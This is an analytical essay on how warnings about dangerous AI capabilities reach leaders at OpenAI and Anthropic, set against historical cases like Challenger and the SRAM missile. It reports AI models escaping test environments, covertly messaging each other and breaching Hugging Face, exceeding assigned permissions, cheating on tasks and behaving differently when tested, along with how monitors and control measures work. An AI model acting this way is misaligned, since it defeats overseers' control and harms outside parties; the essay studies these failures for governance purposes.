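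Cost and authority seem to better explain when leaders acted on a warning. Peurifoy could order safer designs for new weapons himself, and the first of them entered the stockpile within about three years of the Fowler letter. For older weapons, the evidence about fire was the same, but he needed the agreement of the armed services, which would have to give up money and readiness. LeMessurier was in a better position because Citicorp, which had to pay for the remedy, owned the tower and stood to lose it if he was right.

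Glenn and the newspapers clearly helped change the outcome in 1990, but the Cold War was also ending, which made missiles on runway alert less valuable. New computer simulations had shown that some warheads were more likely to explode accidentally than anyone had thought. Drell's panel praised the government for quickly modifying nuclear artillery shells to address another safety problem, so the same bureaucracy could act fast when it wanted to. Because so much changed at once, nobody can tell whether Peurifoy's persistence would have been enough in 1980, or whether the SRAM would have come off alert in 1990 without him.

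The three cases show that leaders sometimes listen before a disaster, since neither Compton nor Citicorp's executives had seen one. But we can't tell from them how often leaders listen, because we know only of the successes that someone eventually described. These may be unusually dramatic, or flattering to the person telling the story. LeMessurier, for example, gave many lectures on the Citicorp repairs.

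Peurifoy's campaign also counts as a success only because no weapon exploded while he waited. If three bombers carrying the missile had burned in those years, each with a 1% chance of causing a nuclear explosion, there would still have been a 97% chance of no nuclear explosion, so the lack of one is hardly evidence that the delay was safe. If the wind in North Dakota had blown the other way, the Fowler letter might now be a standard example of a warning that leaders ignored.

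## How do findings about dangerous AI capabilities reach the people who decide?

Peurifoy and his colleagues spent nearly 16 years looking for someone who would take the SRAM off alert. AI companies' safety frameworks are meant to spare their staff that kind of search by settling in advance who receives a dangerous test result, such as a finding that a model can help design a pathogen, and who has to decide what to do about it.

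### OpenAI's route

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for each of three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cyber, and the ability to speed up AI research. A model at the High threshold makes existing ways of causing severe harm much easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical threshold creates a new way of causing severe harm, and OpenAI needs safeguards even while developing it. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

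A finding travels like this:

1. Staff run automated tests on the model. OpenAI has fixed in advance which scores suggest that a model may have reached a threshold.
2. Staff compile the scores, and anything that affects how to read them, into a Capabilities Report.
3. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from different parts of the company, decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. It can first ask for a deeper investigation, such as laboratory studies by outsiders.
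4. If the model has crossed, staff write a Safeguards Report on how it could cause harm, how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains.
5. The group recommends releasing the model, testing the safeguards further or strengthening them.
6. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions.

Only one committee stands between the testers and the leaders, so fewer findings should get lost than on the route from Boisjoly to Aldrich. Employees can also ask for a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation, except where the information is too sensitive. This could help them catch omissions. When NASA's 18 pages on the O-rings were condensed to one, an engineer entitled to read that page might have noticed that it didn't mention temperature.

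The group can only make recommendations, though, and under the framework these should be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This is reasonable for a committee that could otherwise hold up every product, but it makes a mild recommendation hard to interpret. The group may have thought the danger was small, or it may have asked for as much as it thought leaders would tolerate. Leaders would be better able to tell which if they also read the Capabilities Report.

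The framework also describes when other considerations may outweigh a finding that everyone believes. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must publicly announce the change, judge that the overall risk doesn't meaningfully increase, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to address its new legal duties, and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. By August OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, most of that framework dated from 2023, when many of the dangers it describes were still theoretical.

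### Anthropic and the other companies

Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with a new version in February 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks the new version's most important promises are about reporting and vetoes. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report that covers the dangers it sees, the evidence, the safeguards and a review of past decisions. Before big advances in capability, the chief executive, another senior executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (an independent body that helps choose the board) have a chance to say no.

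Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's new policy as a plan rather than a set of commitments, because the company can change it at any time. The earlier policy committed Anthropic to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risks were under control, and the new one doesn't. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, defends the change as necessary for flexibility.

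| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the tests | Its own specialists in each kind of danger | Its own staff |
| What they write | A Capabilities Report and, if needed, a Safeguards Report | A Risk Report every three to six months |
| Who reviews it | The Safety Advisory Group | Outside evaluators, for some sections |
| Who decides | Leadership | Senior executives, subject to vetoes |
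| What the board does | A committee oversees leadership's decisions | Can veto big advances in capability |

OpenAI's route starts whenever a new model might cross a threshold, so it should be quick, but it covers only one model at a time. Anthropic's Risk Report covers the whole company, but its evidence is some weeks old by the time anyone reads it. The August 2026 report, for example, described the situation on 15 July. However, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also describes a separate review that takes place before the company uses a new model internally.

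Amazon's framework sends results above a threshold to named senior executives. At other companies, it is often unclear who would decide. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the frameworks of twelve companies, including Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. For steps as significant as pausing development, most of the frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" and didn't make clear who had the final decision or a veto. A tester at such a company could know which score is alarming but not who should be told about it.

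### How the frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. They graded each framework against 65 criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and gave a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so impossible criteria don't explain most of the low scores.

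Governance, which includes who decides and who checks, had the widest gap between the median score (20%) and the score for copying the best practice on each point (75%). It should be one of the easier things to fix, because other industries worked out long ago how to organise audits and risk committees, whereas nobody has much experience of measuring whether an AI model is dangerous.

Two of the criteria directly concern whether anyone can challenge management. The first is having an executive whose job is risk. Anthropic scored 75% on this, Microsoft, Cohere and G42 scored 25%, and the other eight companies scored zero. The second is having internal auditors, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero. In the experiments on the deaf effect, people took a warning less seriously when reporting problems wasn't part of the messenger's job. At a company without a risk officer or auditors,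 every warning about a model may come from someone whose job doesn't include reporting problems.

All twelve companies scored below 25% for stating how much risk they would accept. If a company's limit is "severe" or "unacceptable" risk rather than a number like the launch director's 5%, its leaders can go ahead after an alarming result without saying whether they doubt the result or accept the danger, so later failures are hard to classify.

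The scores are based on documents. A company might have an effective head of risk whom its framework never mentions, or a good framework that nobody reads. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that they scored whether a commitment was present more than how good it was. Their benchmark comes from an earlier proposal by one of them, so a company might fairly object to being judged by the researchers' own standard. Anthropic has since replaced its framework, so its 34% score may be out of date.

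### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

The first version of OpenAI's framework, from 2023, made a single group, the Preparedness team, responsible for running the tests, forecasting risks and reporting regularly to the Safety Advisory Group. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. An OpenAI spokesperson told the technology site TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team."

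According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the Financial Times said senior staff in existing teams had taken over responsibility for areas such as biology and cyber. OpenAI said it had research leaders for cyber, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, who all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. TNW, which hadn't asked OpenAI for comment before publishing, concluded that neither side disputed the arrangement itself. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run the risk team for about five months, moved to studying the implications of AI that improves itself.

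For warnings, whom the testers work for matters more than whether the name survives. TNW describes them as working inside the teams that ship the product, so each finding would go to someone whose launch it might delay. According to OpenAI's statement, they report to the head of safety. Both could be true if testers work in one team every day but answer to a manager in another, in which case much depends on who decides their promotions.

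TNW also gives the case for splitting the team, which is that people who work beside the engineers see the model earlier and understand it better, while a central office can become a place where warnings are filed and forgotten. But specialists who each look at one danger may each report a tolerable risk when the combined risk is not tolerable, like the three teams that each rated their own part of the rocket acceptable. If OpenAI's three leaders do report to one person, that person can still add up the risks.

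### Why the results are hard to judge

Tests of AI models give less clear results than a shaking test for batteries, which a battery either passes or fails. Even a complete and honest report on an AI model can leave a leader unsure what to believe.

Failing a test is weak evidence that a model lacks a skill. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of breaking into a well-defended network each time it tries. If testers give it 20 attempts, there is about a 36% chance that every attempt fails, and the testers may conclude that it lacks the skill. An attacker who lets it try 50 times has a 92% chance of getting in. Attackers may also find better tools or instructions than the testers used, so OpenAI treats a model's test results as a lower bound on its abilities.

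For this reason, the most that testers can often say is that they can't rule a danger out. How much this tells a leader depends on how often they say it. Suppose one new model in ten is dangerous, and the tests fail to clear 95% of the dangerous models and 20% of the harmless ones. Hearing "we can't rule it out" then raises a leader's estimate of the chance of danger from 10% to 35%. But as models improve, they start to pass tests that were once too hard for them. If the tests now fail to clear 90% of the harmless models, and still 95% of the dangerous ones, the same warning raises the estimate only to 10.5%. It is then much less informative than the cautious adviser's warnings in the earlier example, and leaders will be tempted to stop listening just as the models become more dangerous.

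Anthropic's August 2026 report discusses an unreleased model, Model 2, that is better than the company's strongest public model at many internal tasks. Anthropic was less confident about this model than it had been in earlier reports because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities" (quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*). Its staff were already using Model 2 heavily.

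Small choices in test design also change the result. In November 2026 Anthropic warned other developers that scores can depend on whether questions are multiple-choice and on the order of the answers, and that a model that handles the first message well may no longer do so by the fifth. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes the company's advice that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it." Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested, and Anthropic's report lists this among its limitations.

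Then someone has to compare the result with the threshold. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. The framework doesn't specify how many systems that means. The essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the High threshold for cyber is vague, that the Critical one is extremely high, and that it is unclear how much assurance OpenAI would require of its safeguards.

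Companies can also change their thresholds. Anthropic's August report reworded two of them. Its threshold for biological weapons had covered models that significantly help an attacker, and now covers those that can stand in for scarce human experts, according to the Russian article *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026; roughly, "Anthropic accepted chats with its bioweapon filters off for 11 months"). Companies have decent reasons to revise a threshold they wrote before seeing the models it applies to. But when the same document redefines a threshold and reports that the company's models are acceptable, it's difficult to tell whether they would have been acceptable under the old wording. Anthropic did at least list the changes. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without explaining why, so outsiders can't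 tell whether those companies were fixing a mistake or backing away from a promise.

### What outside reviewers made of Anthropic's reports

Anthropic lets the evaluation group METR review parts of its Risk Reports. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report hadn't adequately supported its conclusion about the risk from AI that automates AI research, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

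In its August risk report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers didn't intend, as low, up from "very low" in February. METR's best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do such harm (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one.

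A busy executive could read the two documents and notice only that they reach the same conclusion. The difference in their reasons matters more, because a model that is safe because of good safeguards may stay safe as it becomes more capable, while one that is safe because it isn't capable enough to be dangerous will not. If METR is right, the reassurance will stop holding at some point, and nobody knows when.

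This review was fairly light. The three reviewers worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed parts of it, though it did neither. The internal version included examples that the public one left out, and these led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Leaving them out made the company look safer, though withholding details can be justified.

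METR had much more access for its next project, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI doing research probably caused most of the change. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of progress, and the range is wide enough that readers can disagree about whether the company has already passed it or has seen only a modest improvement. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought the company had passed it.

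METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These findings are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low. The disagreement is over whether that warning is already due.

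Outsiders can't fully check the conclusions of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to put it together. So Anthropic's leaders, who can see all the evidence, may not be in a much better position to judge than METR.

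### What no report contained

A reporting route doesn't help if nobody has found the danger. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that stop Anthropic's models from helping to make biological weapons weren't working on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. About 50,000 vetted contractors had 133 million conversations there, according to the Russian article. A setting intended for employees had switched off both the filters and the logs, so the monitoring systems had no logs to check. The February Risk Report didn't treat these platforms as a possible source of risk.

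After discovering the gap, Anthropic had one of its models search all the conversations. The search turned up 1,197 suspicious ones, of which 757 came from the company's own teams. Staff read 62 closely and found no clear case of malicious use. Anthropic had been lucky, and it sensibly concluded that it probably had other problems it didn't know about, whereas Dillon and Tinsley's participants usually took a near miss as good news.

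Of the six steps, the one that failed here was noticing, and that would have been true however open the executives had been. Such failures may be common, since most of the twelve frameworks scored close to zero on looking for risks that the company hasn't already thought of. The frameworks list a few dangers in advance and test for those, a little like the planners at Hixon, who worried about the overhead wires and not the train.

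Anthropic also asked its model Mythos 5 to assess the August report, with access to internal documents. Mythos 5 wrote that the report was mostly candid, but that one section was more reassuring than the full record justified and that the most informative incident was missing. Anthropic called the review fair and published it. An AI reviewer can't lose a promotion for criticizing a report, which removes one of the usual reasons for keeping quiet. However, the report is about whether models can be trusted, so it is unclear how much weight a model's opinion of it deserves.

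### One finding from test to release

In early August 2026, OpenAI was testing Astra, an unreleased model. Within a few days, on the evening of 6 August, the company concluded from coding and cybersecurity results and experts' assessments that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyber. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). At NASA, by contrast, the first test that showed the booster joint opening under pressure came nearly nine years before Challenger's last launch.

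Without waiting for proof, OpenAI stopped all internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, began monitoring everything the model did as an agent, and said it would ask government agencies and safety organisations to test it. Those who wanted to carry on had to show that it was safe, as Drell's panel had wanted for nuclear weapons, whereas Thiokol's engineers had been expected to show that the motor would fail.

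On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company had also built a route for warnings that takes minutes instead of weeks. Automated monitors watch the models in training and testing, and page the safety, security and research teams if they detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it watches.

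This is a success by the test used throughout, because the finding reached leaders quickly, they believed it enough to act, and they accepted what OpenAI called "great cost and delays". It's less clear how much credit the framework deserves. Weeks earlier, OpenAI's own models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI gives that incident as another reason for slowing down, and leaders are much easier to convince just after an accident. Keeping staff may also have been a motive, since Andrew Freedman, who runs an AI safety nonprofit, told Axios that even more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause.

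The written rules were also unfinished. In April 2025 OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level, but it was still rewriting the framework when Astra possibly reached one. The existing version requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified good enough safeguards, but has no rule for a model that is only possibly Critical. Leaders therefore had to improvise. OpenAI halted some of the work on Astra and continued the rest under tighter security, which may well have been the right answer.

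Anthropic's leaders answered a similar question differently that week. Four days before OpenAI described its pause, Anthropic said that its most capable models didn't require one as long as it followed the safeguards in its report. The companies had different models and different evidence, so they could both be right. But Anthropic had also recently found its models gaining access to systems they weren't supposed to reach, after staff accidentally left them connected to the internet during testing. A worrying result evidently doesn't determine what a company does next, even when the company has written a framework for responding to it.

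OpenAI later said Astra had in fact reached the Critical threshold. It decided to release the model widely but at first limit its most powerful cyber abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*. It warned customers that the safeguards might sometimes interrupt legitimate work. The decision did not breach the framework, which allows the release of a dangerous model if safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. David Robinson, the lead writer of the safety report on Astra, resigned in October 2026 and said the companies building AI aren't being nearly careful enough, as Mowshowitz recounts in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*.

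OpenAI's two August announcements describe the finding and the decision, but not what the Safety Advisory Group recommended in between. TNW noted that the company hadn't said who made the decision. The announcements could have read the same if the group had recommended a complete halt and leadership had chosen a partial one.

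## How have AI company leaders responded to warnings from their staff?

AI companies rarely publish advice their leaders rejected. Outsiders learn of it mostly from resignations, leaked messages and accident reports, so the known cases are skewed towards failures, as they are in disaster inquiries.

### Before 2026

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed him, gave examples on the podcast The TED AI Show in May 2024. She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had several times given it inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to quit, and Altman was back within five days. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal concluded that it resulted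 from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

In most of the earlier cases, the warning had to reach a chief executive or someone below one. If Toner is right, information about safety reached OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, but either didn't reach the board, which could overrule him, or had changed by the time it did. That would be a channel failure, although Toner didn't describe a particular warning of catastrophe that Altman had kept from the board.

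Jan Leike co-led an OpenAI team that studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI had promised the work a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that he had long disagreed with the leadership about the company's core priorities. Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. The leaders had clearly heard the warning, and Altman didn't dispute it, so this looks like a failure to prioritize safety. But it was easy for Altman to agree in public once Leike had left, and his reply doesn't show what he believed while they were still arguing.

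In February 2025, members of Anthropic's safety team told the chief executive, Dario Amodei, that people might be able to use Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the company was about to release, to make biological weapons. Amodei ordered more tests, although rivals were preparing their own releases and he was closing an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relies on reporting by Bloomberg.

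The warning was a false alarm, but Amodei was right to check it, though he called the delay painful. Checking was easier for him than for the officials who heard about the SRAM missile, because a few days of tests could settle the question and Anthropic already had a policy for such cases. The policy required stronger safeguards, or a postponement, for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical knowledge make the kind of weapon the warning concerned. Because the tests were reassuring, he did not have to decide whether to hold the model back for months.

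### The signs before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. By then, people at OpenAI had been seeing signs of trouble for more than six weeks.

In late May an internal team saw a model exchanging messages and going online when it wasn't supposed to do either, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI doesn't say whom the team told, if anyone. Models often find small ways to cheat on their tasks, so the team may have dismissed this as another cheat. In that case, the failure was partly that nobody had worked out what the activity implied. If the team did understand but its report went no further than a manager, the failure was in the reporting channel.

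On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. The staff who responded traced it to the models, which were using their improvised way of exchanging messages to move through OpenAI's network. The on-call staff decided that the tests didn't need to stop (Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*). The information had now reached people who apparently could have acted on it. OpenAI's account doesn't give their reasons. They may have thought the activity was harmless, which would be a credibility failure, or worrying but not worth interrupting the tests for, which would be a priority failure.

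They may also have felt that stopping the tests wasn't up to them. After the breach, OpenAI set clearer rules for when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. Since the company needed to clarify these things, some staff probably hadn't known them, like the doctors at Children's Hospital Boston who each thought someone else was in charge.

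The models' activity caused an outage on 4 July, and the next day OpenAI opened a security incident. The security team closed the gaps it knew of, and the tests resumed. The leaders of this response didn't know that the models had been messaging one another, or why that mattered, even though another team had seen some of the messages in May. Of the three cases, this is the clearest failure to pass information on. The models got into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, six days after the response began and two weeks after the on-call staff had let the tests continue.

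Splitting the evidence between teams made it look weaker than it was. Suppose a careful observer in the spring would have put the chance of a break-in by the models that summer at 1 in 1,000, and each of the three signs was five times as likely to appear if a break-in was coming. Someone who saw only one sign should have raised the estimate to about 0.5%, and someone who saw all three, to about 11%. The signs had a common origin, so 11% is too high, but the gap would still have been large. Each team might have made a defensible decision with the evidence it had.

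OpenAI wrote in its summary that, with the benefit of hindsight, some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in the technical report released the same day, as quoted by Axios, it wrote "could have". The first wording implies that the warnings were credible, and the second only that someone might have acted on them. The on-call staff deserve some allowance for hindsight, because nobody outside the company knows how many other alerts they handled that month or how many led nowhere. But they already knew that the models had caused this alert when they made their decision.

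### The e-mails about monitoring

Months before the breach, two OpenAI employees warned top executives by email that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The New York Times reported the exchange in September 2026, in a story that DT Next carried in full and The Straits Times ran as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The reporters had seen messages, but the claim that OpenAI added no protection comes from the employees, who spoke anonymously.

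OpenAI's later findings support the employees, who had named a specific weakness that turned out to matter. The company already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It used them on many of its training runs, but not on the tests that led to the breach. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have caught the activity and paged the security team more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, since OpenAI had by then improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident. It's also unclear whether the employees' e-mails were about these particular tests.

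They weren't asking for anything ruinous either. At roughly 20% more computing, monitoring would probably have slowed the tests somewhat without stopping them.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Times that the company was committed to safety and took security concerns seriously, that it had internal channels for reporting them, and that it recognised "a need to move faster" on security. In the story, at least, Pusateri didn't deny the exchange. The point about channels hardly answers the complaint, because the employees had already reached top executives. (The Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, as the story discloses, so it isn't a disinterested party.)

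On the evidence of OpenAI's conduct after July, the executives hadn't really believed the employees, which makes this a credibility failure. Their reply sounds like a priority failure because they gave a deadline as their reason and didn't call the danger unreal, but people also say they have no time for something when they think it's too unlikely to discuss. Under the test used for the rocket launch, it is a credibility failure if fully convincing the executives would have changed their decision. OpenAI's later actions suggest that it would have. The company locked away the model most responsible and paused some of its training, and Altman called the breach the first he had experienced "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

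The breach changed the executives' beliefs, but it also made inaction much riskier. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, other states asked it to preserve documents, and employees of several AI companies met to discuss what to do. Executives who had believed the e-mails but put their deadline first might have changed course for those reasons alone. Altman's remark may not help much, because employees told the Times that he isn't closely involved in security and that the president, Greg Brockman, and the chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily decisions. The Times doesn't say which executives answered the e-mails, and Altman may never have seen them. To tell whether the executives disbelieved the warnings or gave them too low a priority, one would need to know how likely they thought a breach was, and how likely it would have had to be before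 they paid for monitoring.

Leaders' responses to similar warnings give some indication of how they treat warnings of catastrophic risk. Employees told the Times they had raised concerns about testing for months, but executives dismissed them or acted too slowly. Complaints about security began before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, according to *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026), a Reuters story in the Deccan Chronicle.

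Outsiders who warned OpenAI had mixed experiences. In July the security company Hacktron showed OpenAI a way into its systems, and Stuckey wrote that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September a nonprofit, the Objective-See Foundation, reported a flaw that exposed users' private chats on a compromised device. The report stalled in the official reporting programme until one of the foundation's analysts, Patrick Wardle, contacted Stuckey and some friends at the company, who responded well. OpenAI then fixed the flaw. Stuckey's first reply to Hacktron resembles the deaf effect because it addressed the researchers' conduct and not the flaw they had found. Wardle faced a channel failure, which he got around only because he knew people at the company.

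The Times had reason to look for failures, and researchers whose reports OpenAI handled promptly would have had no failure to describe. Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed that their models escaped from tests too, so poor test security isn't unique to OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks OpenAI's security was especially bad but that the other companies' wasn't much better.

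### The model OpenAI kept back

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its assigned task and permissions, or for how it reports its work to users. Jain described a trade-off in which a model that is careful about its limits may give up too easily, and GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at persisting (CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). OpenAI therefore gave up an improvement that customers would probably have liked. According to the Times, the company's own researchers had raised the concerns.

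The worry was much the same as in the spring, that models would do things nobody had authorised, but this time it prevailed. It must have helped that OpenAI had disclosed the week before that its latest model had got past new safeguards and onto the internet. The warning also came from Jain, whose job is to judge whether models are safe, while the Times does not indicate that the two employees had any such authority.

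Another difference is what happens when leaders do nothing. A company doesn't release a model until someone approves it, so researchers who doubt a new model only have to withhold approval or persuade someone else to. Tests already under way continue until someone stops them, so the two employees had to get busy executives to change a plan, which is much harder.

Not releasing a model also protects against only some dangers. OpenAI never meant to release the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach. Keeping GPT-6.1 Astra from customers protects them from an agent that exceeds its instructions, but does nothing about what the model might do inside OpenAI, which was the danger the e-mails were about. However, OpenAI said in the same month that it was pausing training of its most advanced models, which addresses the internal danger more directly.

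### What staff asked for in the autumn

Jacob Coxon spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the two companies were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that improves itself. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026).

Jacob's colleagues had already heard his warnings. "Jacob took the group chat public," one Anthropic employee wrote in messages quoted in a New York Times story carried by The Irish Times. Workers at several AI companies then urged their top executives to pause development until better safeguards existed. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced a Coalition of Concerned AI Staff to help employees hold their companies to their safety commitments, and asked those who stayed in their jobs to think about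 how to use their leverage.

Some of Coxon's former colleagues went further than he did. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, estimated a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade, and wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for controlling AI much smarter than people. Samuel Marks, another research lead there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*).

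If Marks is right, Anthropic is the reverse of NASA, where engineers were alarmed and managers were confident. Altman and Amodei have both written publicly that AI could do grave harm. The warnings reached leaders, who seem to have believed them but put other concerns first. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, Chinese rivals were close behind, and executives feared that agreeing among themselves to slow down would break antitrust law.

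Money alone can't justify going ahead, however, if a leader accepts Hubinger's estimate. Suppose a pause by one company would lower the risk only from 10% to 9.9%, because everybody else would carry on. Among eight billion people, that would still mean eight million fewer expected deaths. To defend going ahead, the leader would have to argue that pausing alone wouldn't lower the risk, or would even raise it by giving the lead to someone less careful.

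Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, defends continuing to develop AI. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that it's possible to build AI safely. Altman told his staff in September that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. Lifland (2026), replying for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate a slowdown. Amodei and Lifland agree that the danger is real but disagree about what one country or company can achieve by holding back. If Amodei is right about that, continuing to develop AI may not be a failure.

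In November Axios interviewed more than 20 people familiar with discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic and found that ordinary researchers disagreed with executives over how fast to go, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks*. That seems to contradict Marks, but senior people can worry more about the danger and still be less willing to stop. Staff also disagree with one another. Some interviewees wanted to halt the training of new models, and others were convinced that people could keep control.

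### Did the staff's appeals change anything?

On 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published an essay saying that AI companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. He committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly the access of employees. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It is tempting to conclude that the staff's appeals worked, but the order of events is more complicated:

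| 2026 | Staff | Leaders |
|---|---|---|
| July | More than 1,000 sign a statement on pacing AI | OpenAI pauses some training after the breach |
| By 2 September | | Anthropic promises to say more about pacing within weeks |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns, and others urge a pause | |
| 12 September | | Amodei's first essay |
| 26 October | | Anthropic tells investors about a training delay |
| 30 November | | Amodei's second essay announces the delay to the public |

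Coxon's resignation can't have prompted the September essay, because Anthropic had already written that it would say more "in the coming weeks" about how it would help pace AI, as Fortune (2026) reported on 2 September. The uproar may have hastened the essay or sharpened its tone. OpenAI's first pause also came before the September appeals, and Altman said the breach had forced it.

In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. They said each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. When Anthropic promised to say more about pacing, it mentioned that many of its employees had signed. Amodei's essay takes its title from the statement and links to it.

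The essay's content is also closer to the July statement than to the September appeals. Staff in September wanted a pause. Amodei offered slower progress, evaluators inside the companies, and coordination that governments would have to support, first among democracies and then worldwide. The evaluators and the coordination are close to what the July signatories had requested. But some of Anthropic's senior leaders had signed the July statement, so it wasn't only pressure from lower-ranking staff.

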